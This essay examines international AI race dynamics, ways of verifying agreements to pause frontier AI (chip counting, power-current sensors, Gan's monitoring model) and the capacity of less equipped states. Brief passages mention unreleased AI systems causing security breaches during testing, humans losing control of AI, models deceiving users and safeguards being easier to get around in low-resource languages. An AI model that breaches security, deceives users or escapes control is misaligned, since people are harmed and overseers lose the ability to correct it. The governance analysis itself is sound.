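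### The security dilemma

In these games a state knows what its rival wants, but in practice it has to guess. One state's efforts to become safer often make other states less safe, which can lead them to seek protection too, even if nobody wants a conflict. This is called the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies. British leaders saw Germany's new fleet as an offensive weapon aimed at them, and Jervis thinks they were right. But they often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany, whatever their intentions.

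According to Jervis, the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. In 1914 Europe's governments believed that attackers had the advantage, so moving first seemed essential. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

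AI does badly on the second condition, because a model that can strengthen computer defences can also help break them. Its effect on the balance between attack and defence is less clear. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such methods. Even a mistaken fear could make leaders quick to strike in a crisis.

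Governments are often slow to recognise that others fear them. When senators asked about the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. He was treating a rival's fear as proof of bad intentions. But leaders who understand the security dilemma can make the opposite mistake and attribute a rival's aggression to fear. British leaders in the 1930s took Hitler for an insecure ruler with limited grievances, and their conciliatory policy, in Jervis's judgement, "helped destroy Europe". American officials could make either mistake when interpreting a new cluster of Chinese data centres.

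### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that better information can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In its model, two states race to deploy a risky technology. Each has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its performance in the race. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability that deployment avoids disaster. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory somewhere between the two. The value of a rival's safe victory falls as enmity rises, and at maximum enmity it is no better than disaster.

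The result also depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a lead in performance improves the chance of winning. If the two states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂ and decisiveness is *m*, the first state wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)). A lead of 0.1 gives the first state a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 73% chance when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then improves a state's chance of winning more.

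When states know each other's capabilities, those that see a wide gap compete less, while those that see they are close cut safety to get ahead. Openness is therefore safer when decisiveness is low, but secrecy can be safer when it is high. In the main worked example, the switch happens when *m* is about 6.

In the extreme case, where both capabilities are public and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.09 gives only 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster. Real governments would probably not knowingly accept that risk. The model's leader does because a rival's safe victory is worth only 0.1 to it, barely more than a catastrophe. In a related model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state whose rivalry with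 the leader is moderate uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Believing it was behind, the United States built rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the two countries were close competitors in a race, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite programme. These few examples make the mechanisms plausible, but they were chosen to illustrate the theory and hardly test it.

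In one extension of the model, the state that loses the race can also cause a disaster through carelessness. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version resembles AI more closely, since unreleased AI systems have already caused security breaches during testing. In another extension, a state chooses less safety when its rival cares less about disasters, so a reckless government can lead a careful one to take more risks.

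Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid progress can increase risk, because states take more chances when they think that extra effort will reliably win the race. Their example of hype was talk of imminent human-level AI, which the experts they cited thought was decades away. That example no longer holds up well, since Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. If progress is becoming more predictable, publishing exactly how close the leading states are could increase the danger.

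### Would a lead buy safety?

Many supporters of racing take the dangers of AI seriously and see them as a reason to race. They argue that a rival would not stop if the United States did, so American restraint would only let a government that cares less about safety or freedom win. In their view, it is better for a careful country to develop advanced AI first, with time to spare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay has reportedly been influential in Washington, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use part of its lead to make its AI safe and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Racing might also help safety research, since researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants.

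In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that knows it is far ahead can be careful. A state racing to gain such a lead, however, has the strongest reason to neglect safety while its rival is close, and the rival may still be close at the end.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only to developers who can stop, because finding out that a model is dangerous achieves little if competition forces them to release it. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Even if an AI were perfectly obedient, its owner could still misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war. Preventing these outcomes requires laws and agreements, which usually take time.

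Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing: the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war, or humans could lose control of AI. They consider a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed rival hard to imagine while superintelligence remains theoretical, but much less so if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. They object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China letting the United States win and then either accepting American terms or being defeated with tolerable losses. The plan also requires an American government willing to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. This last objection is strong as things stand, but it would not apply to a more careful government.

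The case against racing is weakest if the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do in that case, although their final table favours racing by 1 to 0. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In 2025 they thought that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries and many frontier models were open-weight. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously racing, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a secret programme might leave little trace, but it does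 count against treating a Chinese race as a settled fact.

Whether a state races therefore depends on what its leaders believe about the danger and about their rival. In the one-off games above, a government that thinks racing fairly safe will race however much it trusts the other side, while one that thinks it very dangerous will hold back once it is two-thirds confident that the other will too. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments share their safety research, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would signal goodwill and make an accident less likely whichever state led, but it could also make racing more attractive. If better safety methods raised the payoff from racing alone from 3 back towards 5, the assurance game would again become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust in the rival would no longer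 be enough to make a government hold back.

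## Detecting a breach in time to answer it

A government that would hold back if its rival did needs a way to know what the rival is doing. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It guards against a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance past an agreed limit, made to gain a lead before others respond. Verification must detect a breakout early enough for the state to act within the response window, which is the time before the breach gives the rival a lasting advantage. If the window is eight months and inspectors take ten to find a secret project, the state will find out too late to prevent that advantage.

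*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment, written for the START nuclear talks, that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. For an agreement to pause frontier AI, the obvious countermeasure is to restart one's own development. Detecting the breach and restarting must together take less time than the rival needs to catch up.

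### What there is to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking large-scale AI development into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody is running a large undeclared one. The available methods are at very different stages of development.

| What to check | Method | Readiness | Main limit |
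|---|---|---|---|
| Where data centres are | Satellite images, power use, permits, company records | In use | Small sites resemble ordinary buildings |
| How many chips they hold | Visits, cameras, tracking from the factory | Visits could start almost at once | The host country must grant access |
| What the chips are doing | Sensors on power or network cables | Prototypes and designs | Nobody has proved them at scale |
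| Whether training records are true | Rerunning part of the declared work | Needs development | Both sides must trust the computers that rerun it |
| How much computing each chip has done | Counters built into the chip | Years away | Makers must redesign and replace chips |
| What a state has not declared | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Ready | Nobody knows how reliable they would be |

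Inspectors could begin by counting chips, which needs no new technology. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates site visits as effective but labour-intensive and costly. Large-scale inspection has a precedent in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

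It is harder to know whether the count of chips is complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A separate Epoch AI project, which looked only at large sites, matched 15% of the chips to particular facilities. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 leading chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

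Inside a known data centre, detection could be very fast. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and running a finished model) and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the experiment used a single chip and a small model, and nobody tuned the hidden training to evade the detector. The method also needs an accurate recording of the permitted work, because the monitor can fail without warning if that recording is corrupted.

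### What the verification reports conclude

The two large reports of 2025 are cautiously optimistic. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, but not one that regulates the computations inside data centres. They expect that five years of serious effort would make the second kind verifiable too. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI in weapons.

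Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and could offer some assurance with little preparation. The other three rely on chips, network devices and sensors, and a determined state could probably defeat them until researchers solve many technical problems. In an earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that the vast majority of methods needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

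The reports disagree somewhat about how soon monitoring technology could be ready. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chip after as little as several months of focused work. Events since then suggest this was optimistic, or at least that nobody has made the effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a device that would record a data centre's network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would most need were the least mature. Counters built into chips, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a tiny field short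 of talent and money, with almost no researchers in China working on verification for treaties. An agreement signed today would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors, satellites, informants and spies.

### How much monitoring is enough

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout and whether the parties would pay for it. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower both pause capability research but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the time to catch up is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead, where *u* is the follower's borrowed progress divided by its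 own progress at the moment the leader stops. When *u* is about 3.9, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of strategic control at 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a country that breaks out successfully takes all of it. Active development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

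| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not answer | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is the prisoner's dilemma again, and both countries race. If monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window lasts *w* months, the chance that cheating goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it goes unnoticed but only 1.0 if it is caught, because the other country then restarts and the two race. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

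Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

- 2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*))
- which simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2
- and therefore to *m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*.

With a 12-month window, the lowest detection rate that deters a secret project is 0.383/12, or about 0.032 per month. At that rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find one.

Each country will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race (2.5 − 1.0), and Gan sets the burden of monitoring at 27 for each monthly finding, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. This limit is above the 0.032 needed for deterrence, so the agreement can begin.

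Monitoring at the minimum rate gives only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. That deters a country that weighs its expected payoffs as the model assumes, but does little to stop one that cheats anyway. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months would need ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, which is more than three times the highest rate either side would pay for. That highest rate gives only about a 49% chance.

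### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's models improve, so the gap between them stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, which has diminishing returns, doubles every year. A follower that breaks out late in the pause therefore covers the same distance faster than one that breaks out on the first day.

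| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which cost more. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556), 18.9 months into the pause. By month 24 the necessary monitoring would cost 1.8, more than the 1.5 that cooperation is worth, so both countries would rather race. A fixed rule that inspectors must detect any breakout within a year also fails as the window shrinks. It is adequate on the first day of the pause, but a follower that cheats in month 12 can catch up in under nine months.

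Changing one input at a time moves the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
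| The follower has equal compute and relies on its own research | Never holds |
| The countries are equal in all respects, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

In the second row, the model stops applying at month 31.8, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a new breakout could succeed. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile.

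The results for similar rivals are discouraging. A follower that has as much compute as the leader, but is six months behind and does all its own research, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would at least allow such an agreement to start. Policies that help China close the gap in compute might make a race more even, but on this model they would also make a pause harder to sustain.

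### How far to trust the date

Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Much of the technical timeline comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A proposes a five-year pause. The model therefore cannot show that a real agreement would last 19 months. It more reliably shows that a pause becomes harder to protect as chips accumulate, even if everyone complies and the visible gap never changes.

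That result depends on compute continuing to grow. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, the window would stop shrinking. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production, and counting chips is among the checks inspectors could start soonest. But a freeze would be expensive, because the same chips serve ordinary customers.

A second assumption in the model, that a country has lost its position once its rival passes it, is more open to dispute. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the leader would have much less to fear from the follower's breakout. The 18.9-month limit applies only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps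 because the follower could exploit it before the leader recovered. Supporters and opponents of racing are divided over the same question of how much a small lead matters.

The leader might cheat too. Gan assumes a constant 12-month window for responding to a breakout by the leader, but the leader is also accumulating chips. If that window shrinks as well, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement ends in month 12.4.

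A government could weaken its own deterrent by convincing everyone that racing is dangerous. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but in the simulation it is 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

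The model also covers one round of decisions at a time and assumes that every finding is true and public. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make agreement easier and false alarms could make it harder.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan treats the resources that monitoring requires as its only drawback. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider those resources usually negligible and argue that the real drawback is the military information that monitoring reveals. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack or out-arm that state. No agreement is possible if one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

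Without the trade-off, states could accept perfect monitoring, and the model would always allow a deal, however tempting it is to cheat and however slow the response. Perfect monitoring would reveal a breach at once, so the victim would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

Adding the harm from exposure to Gan's model could prevent the agreement. If each unit of monitoring did as much harm through exposure as it cost in money, the effect would be the same as doubling the cost of monitoring, and at double the cost the model's two countries never start cooperating.

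Iraq, the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein. Saddam had reason to worry about inspections, since the CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this threat to Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of his fears, but their conclusion about the war is much harder to establish.

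Their evidence from the 1920s and 1930s shows how the trade-off can determine which weapons an agreement covers. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed, even to its ally France, how few military supplies it had.

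Frontier AI looks more like aircraft than battleships in this respect. A satellite can see a large data centre but not what it computes. An inspector inside might learn about unreleased models or military customers. A detailed map of a rival's data centres would also help a government plan the sabotage or missile strikes that some strategists propose as a deterrent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that governments would probably be less willing to bear the costs of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security has been a lower priority, though this may change as the risks become more pressing.

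*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the trade-off may be milder for superintelligence than for AI in general, because work on superintelligence would be distinguishable from most civilian AI and states would not yet depend on it economically. The point about economic dependence is reasonable. The claim that the work would be distinguishable is weaker, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers one day and train a stronger model the next, and inspectors would have to tell these activities apart.

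Other replies are designed to reveal less. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without disclosing the design of the permitted ones. Kimpson's current sensor is appealing for a similar reason, because it can indicate, without copying the model, that a chip is being used for training.

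Harack and colleagues propose a more elaborate version. The operator of a data centre would issue cryptographic commitments, short codes that tie it to a particular set of data and programs without revealing them. It would later submit the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Automated tests would check the originals against the codes and the agreed rules, and only the results would leave the building. In principle this removes most of the trade-off, but the neutral site would hold secrets that the world's best intelligence services wanted, and Harack and colleagues list its security among the problems that still need research. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from military sites, which is cheaper and can start now.

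Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party inspector that reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to resist infiltration, which the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to do. Third-party inspection also has little precedent between two rivals. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that in 58 of 61 verification arrangements under two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other.

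These replies are most promising for large, declared, civilian data centres. They offer much less for inspecting military sites or finding hidden ones, where inspectors need broad access and cannot say in advance what they will see. Negotiators have dealt with this problem before by narrowing the agreement. According to War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

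### Keeping quiet about a breach

A state may discover a breach in time and still not disclose it. Coe and Vaynman point to work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this "disclosure dilemma". Publishing evidence of cheating can reveal how a state obtained it, which makes the next breach harder to detect. It can also weaken other countries' reasons to comply by showing them that another country is cheating. An early AI agreement would be especially vulnerable to the first problem because it would rely heavily on intelligence gathering. If the evidence came from one engineer in a secret laboratory, releasing it could get that person killed.

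Governments may also stay silent to save the agreement. NIPP (2026), an American defence institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This may be why the United States tolerated the Soviet radar for so long.

Silence also raises the amount of monitoring needed for deterrence above the level in Gan's model, where the other country acts on every finding. If it acted on only half of its findings, monitors would have to produce twice as many. The minimum at the start of the pause would rise from 0.032 to 0.064 a month. The countries will fund only 0.056, so the agreement would fail immediately. To keep it going, a country would have to act on at least 57% of its findings at the start and 80% by month 12.

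Shared inspectors and sensors reduce the problem, because both sides already know where the evidence comes from. Another remedy is the challenge inspection, in which a state names a suspicious site and inspectors visit at short notice. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include it. A government could use a secret tip to choose the site and let the inspectors find the evidence openly. The choice of site might still help the rival identify the informant, and any delay in arranging the visit would use up part of the response window.

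## States that lack the capacity to comply

Inspectors may find that a state has broken a rule without learning whether it was able to comply. Unlike the United States and China, many governments have nobody who can test a model, no law that applies to its developer and no team to respond to incidents. State capacity means the resources, legal powers and technical skill a government needs to carry out a commitment. For AI safety, it has at least five parts: compute, skilled evaluators, laws with regulators to apply them, incident response, and diplomats to attend the talks. A country may be strong in some of these and weak in others.

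### What governments have

Researchers at Oxford University counted specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries in 2025. Other governments can rent computing power abroad, which is enough for much testing, although the foreign owner can cut them off. Many countries also have a more basic shortage of internet access. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that about two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were still offline in 2026.

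AI companies usually pay far more than governments do for skilled evaluators who can tell whether a model is dangerous. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found public bodies for evaluating AI in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU. They found none in the six African and Latin American countries they studied. Budget figures are patchy, but Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, and Canada's 2024 budget gave its own institute C$50 million over five years.

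A regulator can do little without rules to enforce. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before officials start using a system. Most OECD members are rich, so poverty probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

Incident response teams investigate breaches, warn others and help restore systems. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The larger number of high-income countries explains only a small part of the gap.

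These states are also short of diplomats. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the July 2026 Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but it may be true of more specialised talks. Small foreign ministries can share negotiators. For example, Tony Oweke, who wrote *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* for the Council on Foreign Relations, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

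### Twenty middle powers

The study by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed account of what the law requires. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the original legal texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

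The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and recorded 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) were binding, and 44 of those came from the EU and Brazil. About half the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, although EU law applies directly in France and Germany.

Testing rules were common but weak. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were in binding law, and 90 allowed organisations to assess themselves. Only 27 provisions created or recommended a duty to report serious incidents, and three of these stated both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two came from the EU and the third applied to Brazil's courts. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU had given that body power to act on its findings.

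Much of this probably reflects choice. Schwab and colleagues scored each jurisdiction on its economic, technical and diplomatic weight, with France at the top and Kenya at the bottom, and found that the scores predicted very little about the jurisdictions' rules. Kenya and Nigeria had drafted some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers, though neither had passed them. Canada had an evaluation institute and the United Arab Emirates had a strong financial supervisor, but neither country required anyone to report serious AI incidents. The European air-pollution data showed a similar pattern.

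The study is limited as evidence about capacity because it leaves out the world's least equipped states and records which bodies exist and what powers they hold, but not their staff or budgets. It can also underestimate informal pressure. For example, a Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

South Africa was the only jurisdiction with nothing in any of the four areas. Its cabinet had approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that News24 then found that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist, and describes the references as AI hallucinations. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026),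 he says the failure "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". Whitehead's *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026) describes the country's absence from that map as a direct consequence. Schutters' *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) reports that Malatsi has promised a new draft by March.

South Africa generally has capable officials, and it held the G20 presidency in 2025, when the group launched an initiative on AI for African development. But it seems to have lacked someone with the time and knowledge to check the draft policy's reference list before the document went to cabinet. That gap will have delayed the policy by nearly a year, and the draft was still several steps short of an enforceable law.

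Governments can make some progress with the agencies they already have. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI. In Chile, according to one expert, a recommendation from the consumer agency led commercial chatbots to identify themselves as AI. India's cyber-incident agency extended its existing six-hour reporting rule to AI-assisted attacks. But an existing reporting duty normally covers only the kind of harm it was written for, so a dangerous model failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment might not have to be reported to anyone.

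### When one state's weakness endangers others

Whether a weak government puts other countries at risk depends on how states' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the main possibilities in 1983. With a summed good, every contribution adds to the total, as with cuts in carbon emissions. A best-shot good depends only on the largest effort, and a weakest-link good only on the smallest. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with an island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, so everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch.

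Suppose that three states make efforts of 9, 5 and 1.

| | Summed | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts of 9, 5 and 1 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| The strongest state adds 2 | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| The weakest state adds 2 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| The weakest state does nothing | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| All three make an effort of 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

If the good is a best shot, the weakest state's incapacity makes no difference to the others. If it is a weakest link, 12 of the original 15 units are wasted because they raise efforts above 1, the weakest state's level. The strongest state would then gain more by paying for the weakest state's next unit than by adding to its own effort.

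Real AI tasks fit these types only roughly.

| Task | Closest type | Why the sorting is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best shot | Several teams may each supply part of the answer, and developers still have to use it |
| Testing frontier models | Best shot | A test in English may miss failures in other languages |
| Stopping misuse of open-weight models | Weakest link | The developer's country may be the weak link |
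| Hosting compute under lax rules | Weakest link | Only a state with large data centres can become a haven |
| Reporting incidents | Summed | The one missing report may be the important one |

Safety research is the clearest example of a best-shot public good, which a single successful effort can provide for everyone. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its users and publishes the method, Barbados doesn't need to discover it again. But the method protects people only from models whose developers apply it, so adoption is closer to a weakest-link good, where everyone's safety depends on whoever does the least.

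Other countries can also mostly rely on testing by one capable country, provided that it shares the results. If Britain's institute shows that a model can help people make a biological weapon, other countries don't need to repeat the experiment. However, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the UN scientific panel's brief of November 2026, reports that users can more easily get around a model's safety protections in some languages with little training data. An attacker can choose the language, perhaps using a translation program, so a model's safeguards may be only as good as they are in its least protected language. Rich countries would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for testing by native speakers elsewhere.

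Weak policing in poor countries matters less to the misuse of open-weight models than the release of those models. Anyone can download a released model and run it where the police are least able to interfere, but a criminal also needs hardware, skill and often materials, which are usually easier to find in richer places. If one capable state allows the release of a dangerous model, better policing in a hundred others can only limit the damage.

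Lax rules for data centres would matter most under a limit on frontier training, because a developer could move the work to the most permissive country. The danger comes from states that can attract large data centres but do not supervise them. A country without one can't host the training, however weak its laws. Some governments may neglect supervision on purpose. In The Tribune's *PM urges unity to confront top technology companies* (2026), the Bahamian prime minister, Philip Davis, warns Commonwealth countries against competing for technology investment with tax breaks and access to citizens' data. Governments could also compete by offering weak safety rules.

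Weak incident response in one country also puts others at risk, since attackers can use its compromised computers to reach targets abroad. Most of the least equipped states are therefore more likely to endanger others through neglected computer security or unreported incidents than by hosting a secret frontier AI project.

### What less equipped states ask for

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks. They proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through shared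 regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Before the summit, Global Issues reported that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome, so the Call is best understood as an appeal.

At the summit, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a common framework for managing AI risks. It would cover testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation and support for countries that need help implementing these. Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI capacity, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* puts at $3 billion.

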